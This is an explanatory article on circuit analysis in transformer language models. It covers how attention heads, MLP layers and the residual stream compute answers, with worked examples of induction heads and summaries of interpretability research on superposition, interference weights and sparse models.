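# Circuit analysis of language models: how attention heads and layers compute an answer

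## What a transformer's circuits are made of

Circuit analysis is a way of explaining how a language model produces a particular behaviour. A researcher picks a behaviour, such as completing a sentence with the right name, finds the internal parts responsible for it, describes what each part computes, and then alters those parts to test the description. The method belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to reverse-engineer trained neural networks. Researchers mainly apply it to the transformer, the network design behind current large language models, and it relies heavily on the fact that the parts of a transformer combine their results by addition.

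### One prompt from start to finish

The natural next word in the prompt "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" is "Mary". *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) used prompts like this to study GPT-2 small, OpenAI's 12-layer model. GPT-2 small is a decoder-only transformer, which means that it predicts the next token and that each position can use information only from itself and earlier positions. A token is a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark, and this prompt has 14 tokens.

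The model first looks up each token's vector in a table called the embedding matrix. GPT-2 adds another vector that encodes the token's position. The result is the starting value of the residual stream, the vector that the model keeps at each position and updates layer by layer. This vector has hundreds of entries in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones.

In each layer, attention heads (12 per layer in GPT-2 small) first move information between positions. At the final token, "to", a head compares that position's vector with the vectors at every position so far, including its own, and turns the comparisons into weights that add up to 1. It then scales a transformed copy of each vector by its weight and adds the results together. The QK matrix, a product of learned matrices, determines where the head attends, and the OV matrix, another such product, determines what it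 writes.

The MLP layer (for "multilayer perceptron") comes after the heads and works on one position at a time. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, passes each resulting number through a non-linear function, and multiplies by a second matrix to get back to the original size. The numbers between the two multiplications are the layer's neurons, and a layer typically has four times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions. Because an MLP layer does not use information from other positions, any information about Mary in the vector at "to" must have come through at least one attention head.

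At the end, the unembedding matrix converts the last position's vector into logits, one score for each of the roughly 50,000 tokens in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by exponentiating them and scaling the results to sum to 1. The difference between two logits therefore determines the ratio of their probabilities. Over 100,000 prompts like this one, Wang and colleagues found that the right name's logit exceeded the wrong name's by 3.56 on average. A difference of that size makes the right name about 35 times as probable as the wrong one.

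### The final vector is a sum

Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, set out the update that layer $l$ makes at position $i$. With the feedforward block written as MLP, it is

$$x_i^{\text{mid},l} = x_i^{l-1} + \sum_{h=1}^{H} \text{Attn}^{l,h}\big(X_{\le i}^{l-1}\big)$$

$$x_i^{l} = x_i^{\text{mid},l} + \text{MLP}^{l}\big(x_i^{\text{mid},l}\big)$$

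Here $x_i^{l-1}$ is the residual stream after the previous layer, $X_{\le i}^{l-1}$ stacks the vectors at all positions up to $i$, and $H$ is the number of heads in the layer. Both lines add to the existing vector rather than overwriting it. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026) gives an update of the same form for a decoder-only model with the gated MLP layers now in common use.

Unrolling the update over all $L$ layers gives the logits at the last position $n$:

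$$\text{logits} = \Big(x_n^0 + \sum_{l=1}^{L}\sum_{h=1}^{H} \text{Attn}^{l,h}\big(X_{\le n}^{l-1}\big) + \sum_{l=1}^{L} \text{MLP}^{l}\big(x_n^{\text{mid},l}\big)\Big) W_U$$

where $W_U$ is the unembedding matrix. For GPT-2 small the bracket holds 157 vectors: 144 from heads, 12 from MLP layers and the original embedding. Matrix multiplication distributes over addition, so a researcher can multiply each of the 157 by $W_U$ separately and read off what it adds to the logit of every token. To see what favours "Mary" over "John", one subtracts the "John" column of $W_U$ from the "Mary" column and takes the dot product of each vector with the difference. The 157 results add up to the logit difference between the two names.

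The heads in an attention layer run independently, and each adds its own output to the residual stream. This is hard to see in the usual textbook description, where the results of all the heads are stacked and multiplied by one large matrix, so the heads look like parts of a single operation. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) pointed out that the two descriptions are mathematically equivalent, because the large matrix can be cut into one block for each head. The separated version is easier to reason about, though it runs slower on hardware.

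Layer normalisation complicates this sum. Before each set of heads, each MLP layer and the unembedding, the model recentres the vector and divides it by a measure of its spread. The recentring is linear, so it preserves the sum. But the divisor depends on the whole vector, so each component's output slightly changes how much every other component's output counts. Ferrando and colleagues treat the divisor as a constant. With the divisor fixed at its value on a given prompt, the decomposition is exact for that prompt, but it no longer predicts exactly what would happen if a component were missing.

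A larger limitation is that the sum includes only direct contributions. An early head may be essential even if it writes nothing that points towards "Mary", because a later head uses its output to decide where to attend. The sum can also overstate a head's contribution if later heads erase its output. In *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023) studied a four-layer model in which one first-layer head's output stayed in the residual stream for two layers. Six of the eight heads in the third layer then erased about 90% of that output by writing its negative. When the researchers stopped those six from reading the early head's output, most of the erasure disappeared.

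Such a head still appears influential in the sum. On the prompt "It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the", the early head's term showed a clear push towards "bottom" over "top". When Janiak and colleagues fed that head unrelated text, the apparent push stayed the same, so it could not have depended on what the prompt said. This is only one head in one small model, but it shows that another term can cancel a large term in the sum, so researchers need to run experiments that change the contributions as well as read them off.

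### Circuits as parts of a graph

Every component reads from the residual stream and adds to it, so a head in layer 10 can directly use what a head in layer 2 wrote. Elhage and colleagues describe such links as virtual weights. The product of the earlier component's output weights and the later component's input weights measures how much the later one picks up of what the earlier one wrote. A transformer is therefore more like a dense graph, in which each component connects to all the later ones that can read its output, than a pipeline of layers.

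*Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) defines a circuit formally. It treats the model as a directed computation graph $G = (N, E)$. Each node in $N$ is a component, such as the MLP layer in layer 5, and each edge in $E$ is a direct causal path from one component to another. A circuit is a subgraph $C = (N_C, E_C)$, with $N_C \subseteq N$ and $E_C \subseteq E$, that researchers hold responsible for some behaviour. The circuit is faithful if the behaviour persists when they ablate everything outside it by replacing the outside components' outputs with zeros or averages.

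The definition doesn't specify what counts as a node. Researchers commonly use heads and MLP layers, though *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) reports that they still debate the choice. Heads work fairly well as nodes because a head's output is a linear function of its input once the attention weights are fixed, so one can trace its effect by multiplying matrices. The non-linear function inside an MLP layer prevents this. Elhage and colleagues left MLP layers out of the small models they analysed, and called this a major weakness because these layers hold about two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters. A circuit diagram that shows an MLP layer as a single node may be correct but explain very little about what the layer computes.

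### Features and superposition

*Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) introduced the word "circuit" for something finer, in work on InceptionV1, a network that classifies images. The nodes of these circuits were features, which are directions in a layer's space of activations, often single neurons, that respond to one recognisable property of the input. The edges were the weights between features. For example, each neuron in one family responds to curves of a different orientation. The weights into such a neuron from simpler curve detectors in the previous layer are positive along the path of the curve and negative for detectors of the opposite orientation. The researchers worked out from these weights how the network detects curves, and when they set the weights by hand to follow the same procedure, the result behaved much like the original.

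Language models have features in this sense too. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) discusses one that Anthropic researchers found in Claude 3 Sonnet. It became active on mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and on pictures of it, and it reached its highest values only when the bridge was present. The researchers also forced the feature to ten times its normal maximum. When they then asked the model about its physical form, it answered that it was the bridge. This intervention is better evidence that the direction affects the computation, because the other observations show only a correlation.

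Features rarely correspond to individual neurons. Olah and colleagues describe a neuron that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. The leading explanation is superposition, in which a network stores more features than its space has dimensions by giving them slightly overlapping directions. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) produced superposition by training a tiny network to compress five features into two numbers and then recover them. When all five features were active most of the time, the network kept the two most important, at right angles to each other, and dropped the rest. When the features were rarely active, it stored more than two in overlapping directions. This overlap causes interference, since one active feature makes its neighbours look slightly active. But rare features are seldom active together, and a non-linear function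 at the output can filter out small false signals. Real models are also under strong pressure to compress features. Halfway through a 50-layer transformer, the neurons in the first 25 layers outnumber the dimensions of the residual stream by about 100 to 1, and all of them have to communicate through it.

Because of superposition, researchers can use either coarse nodes, which mix many meanings, or fine nodes, which they must first extract. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) extracted fine nodes with a sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that re-expresses a layer's activity as a few active features out of a large set, and obtained many interpretable features from a one-layer transformer. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) notes that there are so many of these finer nodes that intervening on each one directly becomes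 impractical. Connections can also overlap, as features do. In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) consider this overlap a central obstacle to extending an account of one prompt to the model in general.

### From specialised heads to explanations

Research on circuits built from attention heads grew separately out of studies that catalogued what individual heads attend to. In *What Does BERT Look At?*, Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019) examined the 144 heads of BERT, a transformer that fills in masked words. They treated the word a head attended to most as its prediction of a grammatical relation. One head linked nouns to their determiners with 94.3% accuracy, compared with 51.7% for a rule that always picked a word at a fixed distance. Another linked direct objects to their verbs with 86.8% accuracy, compared with 40.0% for the rule. No single head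 did well across all relations. The best reached 34.5%, compared with 26.3% for the rule.

The same study shows that a head can give a token a high attention weight and contribute next to nothing by doing so. In the middle layers, more than half of all attention went to a separator token that marks the end of a text segment. Clark and colleagues found that changing this attention would hardly affect the model's output. They concluded that heads probably attend to the separator when their usual function does not apply.

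Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, went further and removed heads. In the encoder of an English-Russian translation model, they found heads that attend to neighbouring words, heads that follow grammatical relations, and a head that attends to the rarest words in a sentence. They then pruned the encoder from 48 heads to 10 and lost only 0.15 points of BLEU, a standard score for translation quality. The heads with identifiable positional and grammatical roles were pruned last. This is better evidence of a head's importance than an attention map, but the encoder kept training during the pruning, so the surviving heads could have learned to do what the removed heads had done. The experiment therefore shows that ten heads can be enough, but not how much the original encoder relied on those ten.

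In 2021, Elhage and colleagues extended the goal of the Distill work to language models. In their view, earlier studies of heads had described attention patterns, and they wanted to explain the whole computation from the input tokens to the logits. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) divides the task into decomposing the network, describing what each part does, and validating the descriptions. A circuit analysis must also describe how the parts connect.

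A complete explanation of the "Mary" prompt must identify the components involved, such as a few late heads that attend from "to" back to "Mary", and state what they compute, here a copy of whatever name they attend to. It must also explain how they connect to the rest of the model, including why they pass over "John". Earlier heads detect that "John" has already appeared, and their output steers the late heads away from it. Finally, the explanation must make a prediction that could fail. In this case, replacing the earlier heads' output with their output on a sentence containing three different names should shrink the model's preference for "Mary". If it doesn't, the explanation is wrong, even if the attention patterns look sensible.

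## Reading attention heads from their weights

A head's weights are the same on every prompt, so a description derived from the weights alone should hold for inputs nobody has tried. This approach works well for very small transformers. Elhage and colleagues took models with one or two attention layers and no MLP layers, regrouped the matrices inside each head into products, and recovered the algorithms the heads carry out. The same products can be computed for larger models, but most of the entries are hard to interpret.

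### Two matrices per head

Each head has four learned matrices. From the residual-stream vector $x_i$ at position $i$, written here as a column, it computes a query $W_Q x_i$, a key $W_K x_i$ and a value $W_V x_i$. The dot product of the query at position $i$ with the key at position $j$ gives a score, and softmax turns the scores for all positions up to $i$ into attention weights $A_{ij}$. The head then adds up the values in proportion to these weights and multiplies the total by an output matrix $W_O$. Leaving aside biases and a constant that rescales the scores, substitution gives

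$$A_{ij} = \text{softmax}_j\big(x_i^\top W_{QK}\, x_j\big), \qquad h_i = \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, W_{OV}\, x_j$$

where $W_{QK} = W_Q^\top W_K$, $W_{OV} = W_O W_V$ and $h_i$ is what the head adds to the residual stream at position $i$. Only the two products matter. One could rotate all of a head's queries and keys in the same way and no score would change, so the entries of a single query vector have no meaning of their own. In GPT-2 small both products are 768 by 768, but each passes through a space of 64 dimensions and so has rank 64 at most. A head can therefore respond to only a small part of what the residual stream holds.

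$W_{QK}$ affects the head's output only through the attention weights, and $W_{OV}$ doesn't appear in the formula for those weights. If the vectors at all positions form the columns of a matrix $X$, the head's whole output is $W_{OV} X A^\top$. Multiplying by $W_{OV}$ changes the content of each vector, multiplying by $A^\top$ mixes positions, and either multiplication can be done first.

Elhage and colleagues use a thought experiment to justify treating the two separately. They imagine running an attention-only model once, recording every attention pattern, and then running it again with the patterns fixed at their recorded values. In the second run, the logits are a linear function of the input tokens.

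### A one-layer model as a sum of paths

A transformer with no layers multiplies the current token's embedding by the unembedding matrix. Its logits are $W_U W_E t_i$, where $t_i$ is a vector with a 1 in the slot for the token at position $i$ and zeros elsewhere. It can learn only two-token statistics, for example that "Obama" often follows "Barack".

Adding one attention layer and multiplying out the product gives

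$$\text{logits}_i = W_U W_E\, t_i + \sum_h \sum_{j \le i} A^h_{ij}\,\big(W_U W^h_{OV} W_E\big)\, t_j$$

The first term is the direct path, which skips the heads, and every other term is a path through one head. The attention scores expand in the same way, to $t_i^\top (W_E^\top W^h_{QK} W_E)\, t_j$ if one ignores position. Each head therefore has two tables, QK and OV, with a row and a column for every token in the vocabulary. An entry in the QK table is the attention score from one token to another. An entry in the OV table is the change in a possible next token's logit per unit of attention to a source token.

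Together the tables describe what Elhage and colleagues call skip-trigrams, patterns of the form "A … B C" in which a head at token B attends back to A and raises the logit of C. For example, if "keep" appeared earlier and the current token is "in", a head can raise the logit of "mind". One table links A with B and the other links A with C, so a head cannot set its effect on each three-token combination independently. A head that raises both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" must also raise "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". The researchers often found such errors in the tables.

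"A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits" reports that most heads in its one-layer models copy tokens. It uses the eigenvalues of each head's OV table to detect copying automatically. An eigenvector with a positive eigenvalue is a weighted set of tokens that raises its own logits when attended to. By this measure, 10 of 12 heads copied to a significant degree. Positive eigenvalues don't prove that a head copies, because a matrix can have only positive eigenvalues and still lower some tokens' own logits, but inspection of the largest entries agreed with the measure. Some of the copying is specific to how the tokenizer splits words. "Ralph" is one token after a space and two tokens, "R" and "alph", without one. Some heads at "R" attend back to the one-token form and predict "alph".

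With a vocabulary of 50,000, each table has 2.5 billion entries. Elhage and colleagues compare understanding the one-layer model to understanding a huge linear regression or a database. We know how the model computes its output, but the tables are too large for anyone to remember what they contain.

### How heads in different layers combine

In a second attention layer, a head reads the embeddings plus whatever the first-layer heads wrote. Write the vector at position $i$ as $x_i = e_i + a_i$, with $e_i$ the embedding and $a_i$ the output of the first layer. The score of a second-layer head then has four parts:

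$$x_i^\top W_{QK} x_j = e_i^\top W_{QK} e_j + a_i^\top W_{QK} e_j + e_i^\top W_{QK} a_j + a_i^\top W_{QK} a_j$$

The part with $a_i$ and $e_j$ is query composition, in which an earlier head changes what the later head matches against. The part with $e_i$ and $a_j$ is key composition, in which an earlier head changes how a source position appears to the later one. The last part involves both kinds of composition.

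In value composition, the earlier head changes what the later head moves but not where the later head attends. The two heads then act like one additional head, with attention pattern $A^{h_2}A^{h_1}$ and OV matrix $W^{h_2}_{OV}W^{h_1}_{OV}$. For example, two heads that each attend to the previous token would combine into a "virtual" head that moves information from two tokens back. Larger models have a great many such combinations. Even if we remove GPT-2 small's MLP layers and freeze its attention patterns, a path from embedding to logits has 13 options at each of the 12 layers, because it can skip the layer or pass through one of the layer's 12 heads. This gives $13^{12}$ paths, or about 23 trillion.

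To find out which heads compose, Elhage and colleagues multiplied the later head's matrix by the earlier head's OV matrix and compared the size of the product with the sizes of the factors. Their published diagram of a two-layer model showed only key composition, between one first-layer head and several second-layer heads. They later found a bug in the code behind it. The corrected diagram still showed this key composition but added other links, including links between two of the second-layer heads and another first-layer head, which attends to the last several tokens. The value-composition paths mattered little, since removing them all together barely changed the model's loss.

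### The induction algorithm, worked through

The key composition in that model produces induction heads. Suppose the text so far is a start marker followed by "Mr Dursley said Mr". An induction head should predict "Dursley", because "Dursley" followed "Mr" last time.

A made-up model has a three-word vocabulary and six numbers at each position. Three record the current token, as 1 0 0 for "Mr", 0 1 0 for "Dursley" and 0 0 1 for "said". The other three start at zero and can later record the previous token. All six are zero for the start marker.

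In the first layer, a previous-token head attends from each position to the one before it, and its OV matrix copies the current-token numbers from the earlier position into the previous-token slots of the later one. In the second layer, the induction head's QK matrix compares the current-token numbers at the final "Mr" with the previous-token numbers at every position and multiplies the match by 4.

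| Position | Token | Current-token numbers | Previous-token numbers | Score from position 5 | Attention weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | start marker | 0 0 0 | 0 0 0 | 0 | 0.017 |
| 2 | Mr | 1 0 0 | 0 0 0 | 0 | 0.017 |
| 3 | Dursley | 0 1 0 | 1 0 0 | 4 | 0.932 |
| 4 | said | 0 0 1 | 0 1 0 | 0 | 0.017 |
| 5 | Mr | 1 0 0 | 0 0 1 | 0 | 0.017 |

Only "Dursley" has "Mr" in its previous-token slots, so it gets 93% of the attention. The induction head's OV matrix then copies the attended tokens to the output. If it adds 5 to a token's logit per unit of attention, "Dursley" gains 4.66, "Mr" 0.17 and "said" 0.09. With no other contributions, softmax gives "Dursley" a probability of about 98%. Without the previous-token head, every attention score would be zero, attention would spread evenly over the five positions, and "Mr" would have the highest logit because it occurs twice.

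A one-layer model cannot use this algorithm. All its heads read the embeddings directly, and the embedding at "Dursley" contains no information about the word before it. The attention score from "Mr" to "Dursley" can depend on those two tokens and their positions, but not on whether "Mr" or "said" came just before "Dursley". At best, the model can attend to earlier words that usually follow "Mr" in its training data and copy one of them. The two-layer algorithm does not rely on these statistics, so it should also work on nonsense. Elhage and colleagues tested this with a sequence of random tokens repeated three times, and the induction heads attended to the right places.

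They also checked this account against the weights. If it is right, an induction head's OV table should copy, and its key-composition term should match tokens with themselves, so both should have mostly positive eigenvalues. All the induction heads were at the extreme positive end on both. The researchers had chosen these heads for their large key composition, but a large term need not have positive eigenvalues, so the selection did not guarantee this result. They report that large models also contain many induction heads built on previous-token heads.

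### What the derivation leaves out

Path expansion does not work through an MLP layer, because the layer contains a non-linear function. One can still compute how each token's embedding affects a neuron in the first MLP layer, and how a neuron in the last MLP layer changes the logits. But no fixed product of weight matrices describes the whole path through an MLP layer from the token embeddings to the logits. Layer normalisation is a smaller problem because it only rescales the terms.

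Even in the one-layer model, softmax complicates reading the QK table, because the attention a token receives depends on the scores of every other token in the context as well as its own. Suppose "keep" has a score of 2 from "in". Among three other tokens with scores of 0, it gets 71% of the attention, but among thirty such tokens it gets 20%. If one of the three has a score of 4 instead, the share of "keep" falls to 12%. The effect of "keep … in mind" therefore varies with context, and an unrelated word can remove most of it. Elhage and colleagues acknowledge this dependence in a note. The tables still show which skip-trigrams a head can promote, but a one-layer model is not literally a list of skip-trigrams with fixed strengths.

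### Interference weights

Large entries in these tables can also be side effects of compression. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, Anthropic, 2026) demonstrated this in a one-layer transformer with MLP neurons, a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens and a residual stream of 256 dimensions. Its direct-path table for tokens has nearly 17 million entries, but training sets only about 2 million numbers in the embedding and unembedding matrices that produce them. Training therefore cannot set each entry independently, and raising the entry for one useful continuation also raises the entries for others whose vectors point in a similar direction.

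Their main example is the word "ACETYLCHOLINE", in which the model has to predict "E" after "IN". The largest direct weight from "IN" points to "utions", a token that never follows "IN" in the training data. To sort such weights from useful ones, the researchers used two measures. Effectiveness estimates how far the output probabilities move when one removes the weight. For a weight $w$ from a source with activity $s$ to the logit of token $j$, which has probability $p_j$, it is

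$$\tfrac{1}{2}\, w^2\, \mathbb{E}\big[s^2\, p_j (1 - p_j)\big]$$

A large weight can have almost no effect if its target is never plausible when its source is active. For example, the weight from "IN" to "utions" was about a thousand times less effective than the best weights from "IN". Helpfulness is the average rise in the model's loss when a weight is removed, so a negative value marks a harmful weight. The weight to "utions" is harmful because "utions" is never the right answer after "IN". The weight can only take probability away from the right answer, so removing it always lowers the loss.

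The researchers found elsewhere too that the size of a raw weight is an unreliable guide, though sometimes a useful one. They replaced the MLP layer with a transcoder, and one of its features was active on newlines in computer code. This feature's largest positive input weights came from position numbers, but another path cancelled their effect almost exactly. The weights that mattered were mostly negative ones from other whitespace tokens, which kept the feature off when attention would otherwise have switched it on. For a feature that responds to Chinese text, however, the largest weights helpfully pointed to sensible continuations.

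The model had 331 million weights connecting its tokens, positions, features and logits, compared with 2.9 million parameters in the transformer itself. Removing the least effective 70% of these weights raised the loss by only about 0.01 nats (the unit for a loss that uses natural logarithms), from 3.38. The remaining 30% was still far too much to read. In a sample of 7,765 weights, 48% had positive helpfulness on average. Keeping 90% of the total helpful effect would take about 2.4% of all the weights, or 8 million, nearly three times the transformer's parameter count. Turner and colleagues conclude that better filtering won't fix this and that researchers need units other than tokens and transcoder features. Measuring helpfulness took a lot of computation even at this size, and would take far more in a model with dozens of layers.

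### Splitting a head into smaller parts

One candidate for a better unit is a direction inside a head. Singular value decomposition writes any matrix as a sum of simple terms, each of which reads one direction and writes another, so a QK matrix becomes

$$x_i^\top W_{QK}\, x_j = \sum_k \sigma_k\, (x_i \cdot u_k)(x_j \cdot v_k)$$

where $\sigma_k$ is the strength of term $k$. Ahmad, Joshi and Modi (2025), in *Beyond Components*, applied this to the heads and MLP layers of GPT-2 small, with 64 terms for each QK matrix. They gave every term an adjustable mask between 0 and 1 and trained the masks to keep the model's predictions on a task while switching off as many terms as possible. In place of what they switched off in the OV and MLP matrices, they fed in activity from an altered prompt.

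The method worked better on some tasks than others. On prompts like the "Mary" one, the masked model reached 70% accuracy with about 9% of the terms, compared with 79% for the full model. For choosing between "he" and "she", it reached 75% with 3% of the terms, compared with 77%. On a task that asks for a number larger than one given in the prompt, it kept 5% of the terms but had an exact-match score of only 0.33.

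Ahmad and colleagues then examined head 9.6 (layer 9, head 6), one of the late heads that copy "Mary". One of its directions separated names from verbs such as "went". Another was strongest on names, often more so at their first mention, and a third picked out the first token of the text. They based these labels on which tokens activate each direction, and they say that the causal role of each direction remains open. The method also assumes that the model's own divisions line up with singular vectors, which are always at right angles to each other. Training does not guarantee this alignment.

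Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, let the data choose the directions instead. They collect queries $q$ and keys $k$ from a head and compute

$$\Delta C = \mathbb{E}\big[q k^\top \mid \text{match}\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[q k^\top \mid \text{no match}\big]$$

where "match" means that query and key agree on some property the researchers have chosen, such as both concerning fruit. Whatever the two conditions share cancels out. The singular vectors of $\Delta C$ then give the directions that carry the property, and the number of large singular values gives its dimension. In an artificial task with two hidden properties, the method recovered the right dimensions as long as both properties fitted into the head's space. When they didn't fit, the head stored them in superposition and the estimates went wrong.

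In Llama 3.1-8B Instruct, some heads attend to the items in a list that belong to a requested category, and they used one dimension for each of five categories. Other heads answer questions like "Which box is the jam in?" after a list of objects and boxes. These used two or three dimensions for an object's place in the list and nine or ten for its identity. Swapping these components between the keys of the right box and a wrong one moved most of the attention to the wrong box, while swapping random directions had almost no effect.

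These interventions make the result stronger evidence than a label based on activations. But some attention stayed where it was, so the heads also use something the method missed. Lee and colleagues have to know in advance what property to look for, and they need text as well as weights. Other researchers split attention scores using features that a sparse autoencoder already found.

### Training models whose weights are easier to read

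A more drastic approach is to train a transformer that has few connections from the start. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI trained GPT-2-style models this way on Python code. After every training step they set all but the largest entries in each weight matrix to zero, gradually keeping fewer entries. In the sparsest models, about 1 weight in 1,000 was nonzero. Each neuron in such a model can read from and write to only a few places, so the model is less likely to spread one concept over many places.

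The researchers wrote 20 simple tasks with two possible answers, such as whether to close a string with a single or a double quote. For each task, they searched for the smallest set of nodes that still did it well when all other nodes were held at their average activation. The nodes are much smaller than heads, down to single neurons and single channels of a query, key or value. The circuits had about one sixteenth as many connections as those in dense models with a similar loss on the training text. Performance got much worse when the researchers ablated the circuit and kept the rest of the model, so by this test the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient.

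The string-closing circuit has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One neuron in the first MLP layer is active on any opening quote, and another is positive for double quotes and negative for single ones. A later head uses the first neuron's output as its key and the second's as its value, so the last token attends to the opening quote and copies its type.

Gao and colleagues used a sparse model's circuit for closing nested lists to predict errors that nobody had seen before, which few circuit descriptions have made possible. One head averages an "open bracket" signal over the whole context, and a later head checks whether the average is high enough for two closing brackets. The average shrinks as the text gets longer, so the model should fail on long nested lists. It did, and so did dense models of similar ability. An unmatched bracket in an earlier comment also caused errors in the sparse model,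 as the circuit implied.

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as dense models of the same ability. At a fixed total size, making the weights sparser gives smaller circuits but a less capable model. Making the model larger improves both, but the researchers had trouble keeping circuits readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and they don't expect the method to reach frontier models. They also trained sparse models alongside existing dense ones, with learned maps between the two. In what they call preliminary results, changing the quote-type signal in the sparse model changed which quote the dense model predicted.

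A small circuit can also misrepresent the model it came from. *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* (Drori, 2026) reproduces the main results on models trained on simple stories, then gives four lines of evidence that the pruning method finds circuits that don't match what the model does. Searching for the smallest circuit that scores well favors any shortcut that works on the task, whether or not the full model uses it.

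Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, studied single weights from MLP layers without choosing a task. They removed each weight and had a language model write a short rule for where in the text the removal mattered. A rule passed only if it also held on new text. Of the nonzero weights they sampled, 15% passed in the OpenAI model and 9.6% in Drori's sparse model, compared with 1.5% in Drori's dense model and 0.4% in Pythia-70m, an ordinary small language model. The rate rose to about a quarter among the sparse models' most influential weights. Sparse training makes individual weights much easier to explain, but most of the nonzero ones still have no short rule that passes.

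## What heads do on ordinary text and when they form in training

Weights are hard to interpret in models with MLP layers, so research on heads in larger models mostly starts from behaviour. Researchers run the model on text, record where each head attends, and look for a pattern. Induction heads are the best-studied case. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) defines an induction head as one that, when a sequence of random tokens repeats, attends to the token that followed the current one last time and raises that token's logit.

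The induction score, also called the prefix-matching score, measures the first of these. For a head that reads $s$ random tokens and then the same tokens again, it is

$$\frac{1}{s-1}\sum_{i=1}^{s-1} A_{s+i,\,i+1}$$

where $A_{s+i,\,i+1}$ is the attention from the $i$-th token of the second copy to the token that came after it in the first. A head that always puts all its attention there scores 1. The score ignores what the head writes, so a high score doesn't guarantee copying. One head in a 13-billion-parameter model scored 0.85 on prefix matching but only 0.20 on a separate measure of copying. Olsson and colleagues also found a few heads in their larger models that attend to the right token and then lower its logit.

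### An abrupt change early in training

Olsson and colleagues followed 34 models through training, from one-layer models to a 40-layer model with 13 billion parameters. They wanted to know how induction heads relate to in-context learning, which is the use of earlier text in the prompt to predict later text. They measured in-context learning by how much lower a model's loss was on the 500th token of a text than on the 50th.

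In models with more than one layer, this gap grew from under 0.15 nats to about 0.4 nats between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training, and then stayed there. Induction heads formed in the same window. The change left a visible bump in the loss curve and didn't coincide with any scheduled change in the training settings. One-layer models, which can't form induction heads, didn't show this change.

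During the change, a model became better at predicting the end of "Dursleys" in the opening of the first Harry Potter book, where the name occurs several times. It became worse at predicting "Potter" in "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before.

The timing depends on how one trains the model. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, varied the batch size $B$ (the number of texts per training update) and the context length $C$ (the number of tokens per text). They estimated the number of training tokens at which induction heads appear as

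$$N \approx e^{13.26}\, B^{0.63}\, C^{0.38}$$

The correlation between predicted and observed values was 0.986. Induction heads take about 55% more tokens to form when the batch size doubles, and about 30% more when the context length doubles. Model size made no significant difference from 50 million to 7 billion parameters. Induction heads did not form with contexts of 16 tokens or fewer, and they were weaker in models trained on text selected to have fewer repeated pairs of tokens.

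### How strong the link to in-context learning is

Olsson and colleagues proposed that induction heads account for most in-context learning in transformers of any size. They gave six arguments for this and graded each one themselves. The table shows their grades for this claim. They gave higher grades to the weaker claim that induction heads contribute something to it.

| Argument | Small models without MLP layers | Small models with MLP layers | Large models |
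|---|---|---|---|
| Induction heads and in-context learning appear together | Medium, correlational | Medium, correlational | Medium, correlational |
| Changing the architecture shifts both together | Medium, interventional | Medium, interventional | Weak, interventional |
| Ablating induction heads reduces in-context learning | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | No experiment |
| Some induction heads also do more abstract tasks | Not graded | Not graded | Plausibility only |
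| The known mechanism should help in-context learning | Weak, mechanistic | Not graded | Not graded |
| Large models resemble small ones | Not graded | Not graded | Analogy only |

Ablations are the best evidence that induction heads contribute to in-context learning. In small attention-only models, nearly all in-context learning appeared to come from these heads. Ablations are harder to interpret in models with MLP layers, because removing a head can also disrupt the MLP layers that use its output.

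In the architecture experiment, the researchers let each head mix a token's key with the key of the token before it. This lets a single layer carry out induction, which normally takes two. One-layer models with this change showed the abrupt improvement, and two-layer models showed it earlier than usual. This is good evidence that induction is enough to produce the improvement, but other mechanisms could also produce it in large models.

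For large models, most of the evidence is timing, and the researchers had only about 15 snapshots of each model's training. They also point out a possible common cause. The models may be learning at this moment to combine heads across layers in general, with induction heads as only one of the results. In the 13-billion-parameter model, they found induction heads with more abstract abilities. One helps to translate between English, French and German by attending to the word whose meaning comes next. Another handles lines such as "July bird: 0" and "blue pear: 3", where the first word is a month or a colour, the second is an animal or a fruit, and the combination determines the number. It puts about 65% of its attention on earlier lines of the same type. These examples make the claim for large models more plausible, but they don't show what share of in-context learning such heads provide.

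### Function-vector heads

More commonly, "in-context learning" means few-shot learning, where the prompt gives several examples of a task, such as "Greece: Athens, China: Beijing, Egypt:", and the model has to answer "Cairo". The model can't copy the answer because "Cairo" isn't in the prompt.

Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, looked for heads that carry information about which task to do. They first averaged each head's output at the last token over many prompts for one task. Then they ran the model on prompts whose example answers they had shuffled, replaced one head's output with its average, and measured how much the probability of the right answer rose. In GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters and 448 heads, they kept the ten heads with the largest effect across tasks. The function vector for task $t$ is the sum of those heads' average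 outputs:

$$v_t = \sum_{h \in \mathcal{A}} \bar{a}_h^{\,t}$$

where $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of chosen heads and $\bar{a}_h^{\,t}$ is the average output of head $h$ on the task.

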